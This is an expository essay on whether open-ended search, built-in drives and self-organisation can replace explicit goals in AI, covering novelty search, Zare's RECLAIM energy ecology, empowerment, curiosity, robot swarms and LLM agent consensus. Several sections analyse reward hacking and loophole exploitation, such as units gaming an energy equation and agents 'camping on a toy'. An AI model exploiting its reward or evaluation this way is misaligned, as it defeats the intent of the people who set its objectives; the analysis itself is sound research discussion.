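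After a much smaller change, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Lehman and Stanley had removed two of the outer walls, so robots could wander off into empty space, where every new stopping place counted as novel. Fitness-based search solved this maze in only 2 of 100 runs, so using the objective instead wouldn't have helped. The main problem seems to be how much useless variety the robots can reach, which depends on the world as well as on how their behaviour is described. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) similarly reports that novelty search can perform poorly when the space of behaviours is vast or includes features unrelated to the task, and proposes adding a fitness objective.

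Doncieux and colleagues found that novelty search can make a population more evolvable, a benefit that doesn't depend on finding a particular solution. They ran it for 1,000 generations in three simulated environments, including the hard maze and one in which a robot arm pushed a ball. To measure evolvability, they made thousands of mutated copies of the candidates and calculated how much of the space of behaviours the copies covered, and how evenly. Both measures rose and stayed high long after the search had reached the limits of the space. They suggest this happens because novelty scores keep changing, which favours lineages that move around the space easily. A population like this could be a good starting point when a designer doesn't yet know what the task will be. But the variation has to be relevant to the task, so the designer still needs some idea of the possible tasks.

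Human judgement can also guide a search. On the website Picbreeder, people evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like from 15 candidates, and others can continue from the results. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) discusses a picture of a skull that users evolved in 74 generations without planning to. When researchers made that picture the explicit objective of an automated search, the search failed to reproduce it in 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each.

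Picbreeder is striking evidence against fixed objectives, but its users were also selecting. They chose images that looked promising and could change their minds when something unexpected appeared. Woolley and Stanley built on this by letting a person pick interesting maze-navigating robots and then request new variations on them. Combining human selection with novelty search in this way was three to four times as effective as novelty search alone. Picbreeder is therefore evidence that search can work without a written target, but much weaker evidence that it can work without anyone's preferences.

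### Good enough, or best of its kind

A minimal criterion is a pass-or-fail condition for survival that doesn't rank the candidates that pass. Hamidi and Deacon connect it with Herbert Simon's view that organisms "satisfice" instead of maximising anything. In the maze with missing walls, for example, a designer could let a robot reproduce only if it stopped inside the original outline. Robots that stopped outside it would leave no descendants, however novel their stopping places were.

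Choosing the condition takes much the same knowledge as designing a good fitness function, because the designer has to find something that early candidates can achieve and that also leads to useful behaviour. If a robot had to reach the goal, probably none of the first random robots would pass, and if it only had to move, the condition would have almost no effect.

Hamidi and Deacon also discuss coevolution, in which environments evolve alongside agents. A designer might let a robot reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and let a maze reproduce if at least one robot solves it. Robots and mazes could then become more complicated together, although no robot would score more for solving a maze quickly. This is closer to natural evolution than a fixed test is, but people still choose maze-solving as the criterion.

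Quality-diversity algorithms look for many different solutions and a good version of each. MAP-Elites, the best-known example, divides the possible behaviours or designs into cells and keeps the best candidate in each cell. Suppose a designer sorts walking robots into ten ranges of height and ten of weight, which makes 100 cells. A heavy, slow robot doesn't have to compete with a light, fast one, but the program replaces it if a faster robot appears in the same cell. Herel and colleagues point out that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. Six features with ten ranges each would make a million cells, though a later version of the algorithm reduces the number.

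*Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters* (2021) explains that novelty search cannot exploit the rewards it finds. If it discovers a robot that almost completes a task, a slightly better robot is hardly different from the first and so gets a low novelty score. Quality-diversity algorithms can make that small improvement because they also measure quality, which gives them an explicit goal.

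Hamidi and Deacon think fitness is good for improving solutions to a problem that somebody has already described, while diversity can produce solutions and even new objectives that nobody had thought of. This distinction is reasonable, but it counts against the strong claim that self-organisation can replace explicit goals, because the search for diversity supplies candidates and something else has to pick out the ones people can use.

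### Programs that only have to survive

Some researchers have removed the score altogether. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, self-copying computer programs compete for processor time and memory, and a program's only test is whether it survives and reproduces. Parasitic programs evolved, their hosts evolved immunity, and the cycle repeated, although Ray had specified none of this. In PolyWorld, a similar system, agents moving around a two-dimensional world began to flock and forage without being programmed to do so.

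Lehman and Stanley note that such systems eventually struggle to produce anything new. Nothing in these systems favours useful programs either, since a program that copies itself well can survive without solving a problem for anyone. Avida, a later system, added predefined computational tasks for its digital organisms. This made it a better platform for controlled experiments, but it also reintroduced an evaluation written by people.

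### How RECLAIM would select its units

Zare's RECLAIM proposal tries to avoid both problems. Its environment would supply streams of data instead of assigned tasks. The proposal is still theoretical, and Zare leaves the experiments to a companion paper.

Each unit is a small neural network in one cell of a grid. It receives a window of data, predicts the next window and sends a compressed version of what it has processed to its neighbours, which can use it as data of their own. Its energy E changes at every time step:

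E(t + 1) = E(t) + αC(t)V(t) − βK(t) − γ

V is the volume of data that the unit processes, and C measures how well it compresses and predicts them. K is the amount of computation it uses, and γ is a fixed cost of staying alive. The researcher chooses the constants α, β and γ. The compression term is:

C = (V_in / V_repr) × exp(−Error)

V_in is the number of values in the incoming window. V_repr is the number of active nodes in the unit, those whose activity exceeds a threshold that the researcher also chooses. Error measures the difference between the unit's last prediction and the data that arrived.

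Suppose α and V are both 1, the window contains 20 values, and processing and maintenance together use 2.5. A unit with 4 active nodes and an error of 0.5 receives 5 × 0.607, or about 3.03, so it gains 0.53. A unit with 10 active nodes and an error of 0.1 receives 2 × 0.905, or about 1.81, so it loses 0.69, even if we ignore what the extra nodes use. Under this equation, a small unit with rough predictions can therefore do better than a larger one with better predictions.

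A unit dissolves when its energy reaches zero. When it has enough energy, typically twice what it started with, it can split that energy with a mutated copy in an empty neighbouring cell. Zare's proposed data include number sequences, text, waves and random noise. Units that specialise in noise should die out because they can't predict it. Zare hopes that units feeding on other units' outputs will form a food chain, so that each improvement at one level forces the others to adapt and the ecology doesn't stagnate as Tierra did.

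### Is survival a fitness function?

Zare accepts that the energy equation formally acts as a fitness function, but compares an ordinary fitness function to a teacher grading an exam and the energy equation to gravity. Gravity determines which structures stand, but it has no purpose that they could fail to serve.

Zare then applies Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become unreliable when people or machines optimise it. A system can exploit a measure only if the measure differs from what somebody intended. Zare argues that RECLAIM has no separate intended outcome, so there is no such difference to exploit.

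This would be a good argument if the researcher had no preference about what evolved. But Zare has to block three ways of earning energy:

- A unit could pass its input straight through without compressing it. Zare expects the cost of running so many active nodes to exhaust its energy.
- A unit could collapse to a single active node, which makes V_in / V_repr as large as possible, and predict badly. Zare prevents this by requiring the maintenance cost to exceed what such a unit can earn.
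- A unit could memorise a short repeating pattern. Zare's defences are to make the data at each location change over time and to divide the available energy among units that crowd onto the same easy stream.

If survival were the only standard, none of these would be a loophole. A unit that lived indefinitely with one node would be a success, as bacteria are in natural evolution. It counts as a failure only because Zare wants the environment to produce cognition. The paper describes V_in / V_repr as an "efficiently computable proxy", because measuring compression properly would take too much computation. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that the energy equation is not a proxy for anything.

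The list of loopholes may not be complete either. A node whose activity is just below the threshold doesn't count towards V_repr. Unless the simulation also silences such nodes, a unit could carry information in many weak signals, amplify them through strong connections and appear to have compressed its data. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al.) reports that evolution often reveals that researchers asked for something very different from what they thought they had asked for. A researcher who writes an energy equation has no obvious protection against the same mistake.

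The energy equation also resembles a reward function. It gives a number to every step of a unit's experience, and a unit that accumulates energy faster can reproduce sooner. The same number affects learning within a unit's lifetime. If two connected nodes have activities x and y, the weight w of the connection between them changes by:

Δw = ηSxy − λw

Here η is the learning rate, λ makes unused connections fade, and S is the unit's reward in that step minus a penalty for processing. A positive S strengthens the connections that were active, and a negative S weakens them. The reward was also a multiplier in the example of an agent with two buttons. RECLAIM computes S from the unit's own predictions, so no person has to assess the results, although a person still wrote the rule.

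Zare is right that the source of a selection criterion matters. A unit can't gain energy by flattering a human evaluator if there isn't one, and Zare builds a broader case for safety on this. But removing the evaluator removes only the gap between what humans rate highly and what they want. A unit could still gain energy without becoming intelligent. Zare partly concedes this, saying that viability might favour minimal survival strategies over cognitive complexity, and that only experiments can show whether the food chain would prevent it.

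### How complex could a survivor be?

The rule against collapse has a surprising consequence. Let n be the number of active nodes in a unit, ε its prediction error, and ε₀ the error of a trivial unit, which Zare calls the baseline error. Take V to be 1, because Zare's condition leaves it out. A collapsed unit has one active node, and its income must be less than the maintenance cost:

αV_in exp(−ε₀) < γ

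A unit with steady performance can survive in the long run only if its income covers the maintenance cost and leaves something for processing:

α(V_in / n) exp(−ε) > γ

The survivor's income must therefore exceed the collapsed unit's income. Dividing both incomes by αV_in gives exp(−ε) / n > exp(−ε₀), and so:

n < exp(ε₀ − ε)

The limit on unit size doesn't depend on the energy rate α or the window size V_in. Making energy more plentiful doesn't allow larger units, because the maintenance cost has to rise with it to keep collapsed units from surviving. The limit depends on the difference between the two errors, and the size of that difference depends on how the researcher measures error.

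The table gives the limit for a unit that predicts perfectly (ε = 0). The trivial unit always guesses the average, or gives each bit a 50% chance of being 1. For bits, the error is cross-entropy, the −ln p loss that developers use to train language models.

| Data and measure of error | Baseline error ε₀ | Most active nodes a survivor can have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers with a variance of 1, mean squared error | 1 | 2 |
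| The same numbers multiplied by 2 | 4 | 54 |
| The same numbers multiplied by 3 | 9 | 8,103 |
| Bits, cross-entropy averaged over the window | 0.69 | 1 |
| A window of 16 bits, cross-entropy added up | 11.09 | 65,535 |

Doubling every number leaves the patterns in the data unchanged but raises the limit from 2 active nodes to 54. Zare proposes that units start with 5 to 50 nodes. With a variance of 1, a unit with three or more active nodes would eventually run out of energy, however well it predicted. Imperfect predictions and the energy used for processing would lower the limits further. An easy stream elsewhere in the environment would also lower them, because maintenance uses energy at the same rate everywhere, and that rate has to be high enough to kill collapsed units on the stream where they do best.

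The limit applies to the nodes that are active at one time, so a unit could have many more that are usually dormant. It also applies to single units, and Zare expects complex cognition to come from interactions among many of them. Still, Zare predicts that the average network will grow over evolutionary time. How much it can grow may depend on whether a programmer averages the errors or adds them up.

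Zare says that the choice of constants matters and plans to vary them systematically. This is sensible, but it could reintroduce an objective. Brains evolved without anyone adjusting gravity to produce them, but if researchers run many ecologies with different constants and continue with those that develop complex networks, they would be selecting whole ecologies for complexity.

### When people want useful work

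The gap widens when someone wants to use the result. Suppose a company wants an ecology that translates documents, but its units earn energy by predicting text. A unit could become very good at prediction without ever translating anything. The company could give units energy for good translations, but it would then need a measure of translation quality, which units could exploit. Or it could grow many ecologies and keep the ones that happen to translate well, but translation would then be the selection criterion.

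A third option is to evolve general abilities first and add instructions later, as developers do when they pre-train a language model and then train it to follow requests. This might work, but the training that made the units useful would need its own explicit goals. Communication could also be difficult, since Zare acknowledges that the ecology's representations might not correspond to human concepts.

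Zare compares the researcher to a farmer who controls the soil and water of a vineyard but lets the vines grow themselves. Farmers also choose the variety of grape, prune the vines and replace those that produce a poor crop. A farmer would dig up a vine that put all its energy into leaves, even though it might survive.

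## Can built-in drives stand in for assigned goals?

Zare's RECLAIM leaves selection to an energy budget in the environment. Another way to avoid assigning a task is to give each agent a general drive, such as curiosity or a preference for control, and let it find things to do. Researchers usually implement a drive as an intrinsic reward, computed from the agent's own experience rather than from success at an assigned task. Training still adjusts the agent to increase its total reward.

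Biology offers a precedent. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that evolution must have given organisms intrinsic preferences of some kind.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its own future. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. For a single step from state s, it is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

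A is the action, S′ is the next state, and the maximum is over all ways of mixing the available actions. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty (a fair coin toss has one bit). The first term is large if the agent could end up in many different states, and the second is small if each action has a predictable result.

Suppose an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right. From a cell in the middle, the four moves lead to four different cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave the agent in place, so there are only three outcomes. Choosing all four moves equally often would leave the agent in place half the time and give 1.5 bits. But empowerment is calculated using the best mix of actions. If the agent makes a blocked move a third of the time and each of the two open moves a third of the time, the three outcomes are equally likely,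 which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) states the general rule: reliable control over N equally likely, distinguishable states is worth log₂ N bits.

An agent can act on this drive by moving to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment, as in the experiments in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022). On the grid above, it would leave the corner and then have no reason to prefer one cell to another. Even a cell beside a single wall has 2 bits, because staying put counts as a fourth outcome. In the 2022 experiments, the agent looked five steps ahead on a grid with four rooms, so that it could take the other rooms into account.

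A short horizon can also hide an agent's control completely. In one of Belikov's examples, an agent makes two choices of 0 or 1, and the environment then displays a 1 only if they differed. The first choice has no visible effect when the agent makes it, and an agent that has forgotten the first choice can't determine the result with the second. The agent's control is therefore 0 bits when each choice is measured separately and 1 bit when the two are measured together.

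An agent driven by empowerment calculates how its possible actions could affect the world without carrying them out, according to *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that the formula for empowerment contains no goal variable. An agent with only this drive would therefore collect options but never have a reason to use one.

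Using the formula still requires design choices. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" picks out the parts of the future that the agent tries to control, such as its position but not its speed. Choosing the sensor is much like choosing a description of behaviour for novelty search. If actions can take any value in a continuous range and the world is perfectly predictable, empowerment can be infinite, so designers limit the actions and add noise. The amount of noise determines how different two outcomes must be to count as distinct.

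### Curiosity, noise and dice

A curious agent can learn a model of the world and receive a reward whenever the model is wrong:

r = |s′ − f(s, a)|

Here f(s, a) is the state the model predicts after action a, and s′ is the state that follows. In an unfamiliar building, this reward sends the agent into rooms it can't yet predict. Each room becomes less rewarding as the model improves.

The drive fails when something never becomes predictable. Suppose a broken television shows a 0 or a 1 at random at every step. No prediction can have an average error below 0.5, so the agent earns 0.5 for each step it watches. It earns nothing in a familiar corridor and will soon earn nothing in a new room, so training favours staying in front of the television.

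Learning progress rewards improvement instead of error:

r = |s′ − f_old(s, a)| − |s′ − f_new(s, a)|

The average error on the television is 0.5 both before and after an update, so there is no progress to reward. Belikov says that learning progress, unlike prediction error and novelty, avoids the attraction to noise. This holds only if the programmer measures the improvement on observations that the update didn't use. Suppose the model predicts 0.5, the television shows a 1, and the model moves its prediction to 0.6. Measured on that same 1, the error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, so the agent receives a reward of 0.1 for watching noise.

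Another remedy is to train a network to infer the agent's action from the states before and after it. Such a network learns features that the agent's actions can affect, so basing the curiosity reward on those features excludes things the agent can't affect, such as the television or the weather.

Belikov also discusses information gain, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the state of the world. Random noise and an unexplored part of a map both cause large prediction errors, but the noise reveals much less about that state. Rewarding both error and information gain therefore favours exploring the map over observing noise.

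An agent that seeks information can keep throwing a fair die for ever. Its uncertainty about the result is ln 6, or about 1.79 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), before each throw and zero afterwards. The agent therefore gains ln 6 nats of information per throw, even if it learned everything about the die itself long ago.

### Skills without a task

Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN) is a method for learning a set of distinct skills. At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill number z at random and gives it to the policy. A second network, φ, tries to identify z from the states that the agent visits. The reward is

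r = ln φ(z | s) − ln p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that number. With four equally likely skills, a state from which the network gives the right skill a probability of 0.9 earns ln 0.9 − ln 0.25, or about 1.28. A state that reveals nothing about the skill earns 0. The agent therefore learns to visit different states for different skills, and an extra term encourages it to vary its actions within each one.

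The skills learned with DIAYN don't have to be useful or even very different. Belikov describes an agent that starts at the centre of a circular arena and takes a small step in a different direction for each skill. The network can identify every skill, although the agent has barely left the centre. A robot could similarly wave its arm in a different pattern for each skill. DIAYN also provides no way to combine skills in a useful order. By default, it discourages the agent from learning two ways to reach the same result, such as placing a spoon in a mug and scooping it in.

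### Camping on a toy

Belikov calls a common form of these failures "camping on a toy". The table gives the average reward per step in four situations after the agent has learned all it can about each. The entries follow from the definitions.

| | Empowerment | Prediction error | Learning progress | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar open floor | 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Television showing random 0s and 1s | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0, if the model treats it as noise |
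| Fair die, thrown at every step | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | ln 6 nats |
| Switch with 16 settings | 4 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that seeks empowerment would rather stand at the switch than walk across the floor. Belikov compares this to the appeal of computer games, which offer many outcomes and immediate, predictable feedback. An agent that seeks learning progress doesn't get stuck on any of the four, but it has no direction once it has mastered its world.

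Two agents can also become toys for each other. If one sends random symbols and the other answers each symbol with its own fixed reply, the sender has full control over the replies. With an alphabet of 16 symbols, this control amounts to 4 bits per exchange, even if the symbols mean nothing.

These are cases of reward hacking, although there is no task to cheat on. Belikov thinks all information-based rewards have this problem and that it probably can't be solved inside the agent. Belikov proposes giving artificial agents an energy supply that can run low, because even people who love computer games have to stop and eat.

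### Homeostasis and Belikov's experiments

Homeostasis is the regulation of an internal variable, such as body temperature or battery charge, around a set point. A simple homeostatic reward is the reduction in distance from the set point:

r = |e − e\*| − |e′ − e\*|

Here e is the current charge, e′ is the next one and e\* is the set point. If e\* is 0.8, charging from 0.5 to 0.7 gives a reward of 0.2, and overcharging from 0.8 to 1 gives a penalty of 0.2. The agent can't come out ahead by draining its battery on purpose and recharging it, because the penalty for draining cancels the reward for recharging. Unlike curiosity, this drive can be fully satisfied. A robot at its set point can gain no more reward and might stay beside the charger indefinitely. Somebody also has to choose e\*, just as somebody would have to choose the working range for Ashby's homeostat.

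In some robotics research, the built-in drive is towards predictability. *Engineered Self-Organization for Resilient Robot Self-Assembly with Minimal Surprise* (Kaiser and Hamann, 2019) describes work by Der, Martius and Herrmann in which a robot adjusts its controller and its model of the world to each other until its behaviour is easy to predict. This tends to make the behaviour stable. A variant called homeokinesis uses a different error signal, which destabilises the robot when its activity stagnates, so it keeps exploring.

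Belikov's main proposal doesn't reward energy directly. Predators and prey live in a simulated world where every action uses energy, and food or captured prey restores it:

e_next = e − c(a) + food, kept between 0 and e_max

The energy level then changes what the agent's actions do:

actual movement = m(e)a + σ(e)ε

Here c(a) is the energy that action a uses, and ε is random noise. The factor m(e) shrinks as energy falls, and the noise level σ(e) = −ln(e/e_max) rises, up to a maximum. If e_max is 1 and m(e) = e, a predator with full energy moves exactly as intended. At half energy, its movements are half as large and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.69.

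A hungry predator therefore has less control over its future. If it seeks empowerment, it should learn to leave its toys and hunt, even though catching prey earns no reward. Belikov plans to measure how much time agents spend on toys, how much of the world they cover, and how low their energy falls before they head for prey. The tests would include a controllable toy, a noisy television and a communication channel between predators. In a control condition, energy would have no effect on movement. Another comparison would use stationary food, because predators might follow prey for reasons unrelated to energy.

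Hunger may have the wrong effect on some of the other drives. An agent rewarded for prediction error could earn more reward when starving, because the noise in its movements would make the next state harder to predict.

The second experiment comes closest to the strong claim that self-organisation can replace explicit goals. It would connect many small recurrent networks, each with its own memory, observations and intrinsic reward. The system as a whole would have no reward. All the modules would use the same parameters, much as cells share a genome, so any division of labour would have to come from their different positions and experiences. Belikov wants to compare four arrangements: no communication, messages between neighbours, a broadcast to every module, or both. The broadcast would be the average of all the modules' messages, by analogy with hormones.

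Belikov doesn't assume that order will follow if each agent increases its own empowerment. The group's joint empowerment need not increase, and the agents could compete or dominate one another. Complex multicellular life took perhaps billions of years to appear after the first cells, which suggests that local communication and adaptation are not enough. One proposed test is whether sensor and motor modules can steer a body through a maze together.

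In the third experiment, a low-level agent would first practise with a reward that combines learning progress, prediction error and diversity. A high-level agent would then choose target states, and the low-level agent would earn a reward for getting closer to them. This system would need goals, but it would choose them itself.

All three experiments are still proposals. Belikov reports no results and promises to publish code as the implementations are developed.

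### Expectations as preferences

Karl Friston's free-energy principle proposes a drive opposite to curiosity. It holds that organisms constantly try to reduce their free energy, which in the simplest case is the prediction error, or surprise. They can do this by improving their predictions or by acting to make the predictions come true.

The standard objection, known as the dark-room problem, is that an organism could avoid surprise by finding a dark, unchanging room and staying there. According to Kaiser, Friston and colleagues reply that a dark room would surprise an organism whose model of the world didn't lead it to expect one. Schwartenbeck and colleagues add that exploring can improve the model and so reduce surprise later.

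Friston's reply works only if the organism's expectations include something like preferences. Active inference, which applies the principle to choosing actions, makes this explicit. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, give the formula for expected free energy, which the agent tries to make small. For one step, it is

G = −E[ln P̃(r)] − I(x; s)

P̃(r) is the probability of an outcome r under the agent's preferences. The second term is the information that the observation s should provide about the hidden state x.

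How curious a robot is depends on the strength of its preferences. Suppose it prefers warm rooms, with P̃(warm) = 0.9 and P̃(cold) = 0.1. It can stay in a room it knows to be warm, or enter one that is equally likely to be warm or cold. Staying gives G = −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. Entering the unknown room gives an average of 1.20 for the possible outcomes, minus ln 2 for the information gained, or about 0.51. The robot picks the lower G, so it stays. If P̃(warm) is only 0.6, staying gives 0.51 and exploring gives 0.02, so the robot explores.

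Kandemir and Çelikok explain that in the standard version these preferences are a prior that the agent doesn't update. A designer who writes P̃ therefore gives the agent an explicit goal, expressed as an expectation.

They also prove that the information term can mislead an agent. After N tries of an action, the information to be gained from another try shrinks roughly as 1/N (0.01 after 100 tries), but the error in the agent's estimate of the action's value shrinks only as 1/√N (0.1 after 100 tries). If early bad luck makes the best action look poor, the information term may soon be too small to make the agent try it again. In one world with four states and two actions, an agent that always picks the highest-scoring action has at least a 1 in 24 chance of abandoning the best action for good.

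Using the square root of the information gain, suitably scaled, fixes this problem. The corrected method has no advantage over existing ones when the reward never changes, but it does when someone, or the agent itself, chooses new goals based on the agent's data. A method that tracks uncertainty only about the current goal can then get stuck, whereas general information about the world remains useful. This is a good argument for information-seeking in agents whose tasks nobody can list in advance, but it assumes that the agent will eventually have goals of some kind.

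### Swarms that avoid surprise

At the University of Lübeck, researchers have used a simpler version of Friston's idea to evolve robot swarms. Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, give each robot two small neural networks. The actor chooses what to do, and the predictor forecasts the next sensor readings. The fitness of a pair is

F = average of (1 − |p − s|)

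where p is a prediction, s is the actual reading, and the average covers every sensor, robot and time step. The formula doesn't refer to the actor, but an actor survives only if its partner can predict the consequences of its behaviour.

In the main simulations, 100 robots moved on a square grid with edges that wrapped around. Each robot could turn or move forward one cell and had 14 sensors that detected whether nearby cells were occupied. The researchers ran evolution 50 times for each of 20 grid sizes.

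Nine patterns appeared: lines, pairs, squares, triangular lattices, swirls, random dispersion and three kinds of cluster. All of them make the robots' future sensor readings easy to predict. In a line, for example, each robot tries to drive into the one in front, and the robots at the two ends face inwards. None of them can move, so their readings stay the same. Crowded grids mostly produced clusters, while sparse ones produced more pairs, lines and dispersed robots. A 16 × 16 grid, where the robots' surroundings were harder to predict, produced the most variety, with seven of the nine patterns.

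Evolution produced lines, pairs and squares more often than random controllers did. For a stricter comparison, Kaiser and Hamann generated 5,000 random controllers at a time and kept the one that predicted best. The mix of patterns from these selected controllers differed significantly from the evolved mix on only 2 of the 20 grid sizes, although evolution formed the patterns more completely on the larger grids. Selecting for predictability seems to explain much of the mix of patterns, even without gradual evolution.

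The robots can repair their patterns. When the researchers removed 12 robots from lines they had formed, the share of robots in lines fell from 82% to 69%, then recovered to almost 80%. Sensor noise was more disruptive. When 15% of the readings were wrong on a 20 × 20 grid, every run ended in random dispersion, an arrangement that a few false readings hardly affect.

To make the robots form lines, Kaiser and Hamann fixed the predictions for the two cells in front of each robot and the two behind it at "occupied", and let the predictor handle the other ten. They then fixed all 14 predictions and removed the predictor.

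| Share of runs that formed lines | 15 × 15 grid | 20 × 20 grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No predictions fixed | 20% | 25% |
| Four predictions fixed | 36% | 90% |
| All predictions fixed | 100% | 100% |

Kaiser and Hamann acknowledge that by fixing predictions they "indirectly specify a task-specific reward". When all 14 are fixed, the robots no longer predict anything, and the fitness function measures how closely each robot's surroundings match a pattern the designers supplied. Demo-Cho similarly scores a swarm against example arrangements.

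Designers can also steer these swarms in subtler ways. Kaiser describes an earlier study in which robots with two forward sensors spread out and drove in circles, while robots with four sensors around them spread out and stopped. Kaiser also changed behaviour by moving obstacles, letting robots share battery charge and adding a reward for returning home. In their 2019 paper, Kaiser and Hamann say that complex behaviour requires carefully configuring actions, sensors and environment.

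A mild version of the dark room problem returned in more realistic simulations. Groups of ten wheeled robots mostly stopped or turned on the spot. Groups of four in an arena full of small boxes mostly drove in small circles and moved few of the boxes, even though they predicted their sensor readings with at least 97% accuracy in a typical run. Kaiser reports that Zahadat and colleagues got more varied behaviour by also rewarding robots for visiting many different combinations of sensor readings. This reward is hard to extend to continuous sensors, whose readings can form infinitely many combinations.

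Kaiser concedes that an approach without a task can't guarantee the behaviour a user wants, but notes that the user can choose from whatever evolves. In choosing, the user still applies a selection criterion, but at the end of the process.

### Norms of the agent's own

Supporters of the enactive approach to cognition would say that all these drives have the wrong origin. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) explains that, on this view, a living thing is autonomous because it continually produces and maintains itself. Its actions succeed or fail by helping or harming that process, so its norms come from its own organisation and nobody has to supply them. Richard Sutton also proposed the reward hypothesis.

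Rafiee and Sutton distinguish whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour from whether its standards of success come from the agent itself. A classifier trained on labelled examples meets neither condition. A thermostat can track its distance from a target, but somebody else sets the target. A reinforcement learning agent can evaluate its behaviour more fully, because it can judge a whole course of action by its consequences, including delayed ones, but its reward function still comes from outside.

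They see intrinsic motivation, active inference and methods that let agents discover goals as progress, because these make the standards of success less rigid. But they conclude that full autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized".

Belikov's predator has something like a need, because its energy affects how well it can act. But its energy can't fall below zero, and starvation only makes it weak and clumsy, so it continues to exist whatever it does. Zare's units can dissolve, but the computer stores and updates their networks for them, and Zare wrote the rule that determines when they die.

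One could reply that organisms didn't choose the laws of physics either, so a rule from outside shouldn't disqualify an artificial agent. An enactivist could accept this and still insist that the agent must keep itself going. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what that would mean for a machine. It could involve battery charge, intact hardware or learned competence. They present their paper as a first step that doesn't yet make these ideas testable.

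### Is a drive just a more general goal?

A drive is an explicit goal if people write it down as a reward or fitness function, and everyone who has built one of these systems has done so. Zhou and colleagues similarly point out that intrinsic motivation adds to the external reward or replaces it, but the agent still maximises a single number. Turner's argument about reward also applies to drives, so an agent trained on prediction error might come to seek new rooms rather than prediction error itself.

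The best defence of built-in drives is that they are useful for many purposes. Zhou and colleagues connect empowerment with instrumentally convergent goals, which help with almost any final aim. Their example is that any society is likely to develop efficient ways to transport energy, whatever it uses the energy for. A designer who can't predict an agent's future tasks could reasonably start with such a drive.

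This generality is a drawback because a reward for having control, unlike one for delivering coffee, rules out very little of what a robot could do. The designer therefore has to build in the purpose elsewhere, such as in the choice of sensors, the energy penalties or the fixed predictions. For an agent that draws pictures, Belikov suggests adding up rewards for empowerment, structure and diversity and subtracting a penalty for each action. Somebody would have to choose the weights of these four terms, and Belikov warns that the agent might still produce barcodes or repeated textures that nobody finds interesting.

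Another limitation, according to Zhou and colleagues, is that an agent that seeks control over its surroundings can become too specialised in them. In the video game Minecraft, it might build a wooden fortress that suits a forest but is no help in a desert. They propose representational empowerment, which rewards an agent for having knowledge that it can reorganise in many predictable ways. For instance, an agent learning to play melodies might combine separate programs for moving up and down the scale into one program with a direction setting.

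Even this inward-looking drive works alongside assigned tasks. In the proposed design, new knowledge is considered for the agent's library only after it has proved useful in a task. A second component then uses the library to earn an external reward, such as one for matching a target melody.

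## What happens when language-model agents organise themselves?

Designers have to write down a drive such as curiosity to give it to an agent, but language models get tendencies from training on human text and human preferences that nobody wrote down one by one. These include answering what they are asked, trying to make tests pass and going along with other people's views. In 2026, researchers reported on several groups of these models that organised themselves without an appointed leader or assigned roles. How well these groups support the strong claim that self-organisation can make explicit goals unnecessary depends on which goals each group lacked. They could seem to be the best evidence yet because their members are far more capable than robots that drop crumbs.

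### Agreeing on a letter

In the simplest task, agents chose between two meaningless letters. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) formed groups of up to 1,000 agents for *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, using ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. *Science Advances* published the work in August 2026.

Half the agents in a group started with the opinion "k" and half with "z". At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of its "friends" and their opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The prompt didn't ask the agents to agree or follow the majority, and nothing rewarded them for doing so. They had no memory of earlier steps.

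Most models still tended to follow the majority. The probability that an agent chose k was approximately

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the lead of k as a fraction of the group, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. β (beta), which the researchers call the majority force, is 0 for an agent that tosses a coin and larger for one that follows the majority more closely. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that didn't fit the curve well.

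Suppose 30 of 50 agents support k, so m is 0.2. With a majority force of 0.5, the next agent has a 55% chance of choosing k. This is less than k's 60% share, so k's lead tends to shrink. With a majority force of 3, the chance is 77% and the lead tends to grow. The threshold is a majority force of 1. Ants on a double bridge cross a similar threshold when the busier branch starts to attract more than its share of traffic.

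Complete agreement requires a stronger force, especially in a large group. With a majority force of 2, an agent in a unanimous group would still choose the other letter about 1.8% of the time, which amounts to about one agent in a group of 50 and 18 in a group of 1,000. Keeping this number to about one requires a force of ½ ln N for a group of N agents, or roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

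In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The largest group that could agree was estimated at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tendency to follow the majority was well above the level needed for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the time GPT-4 Turbo took to agree at 1,000 agents was measured in only one run.

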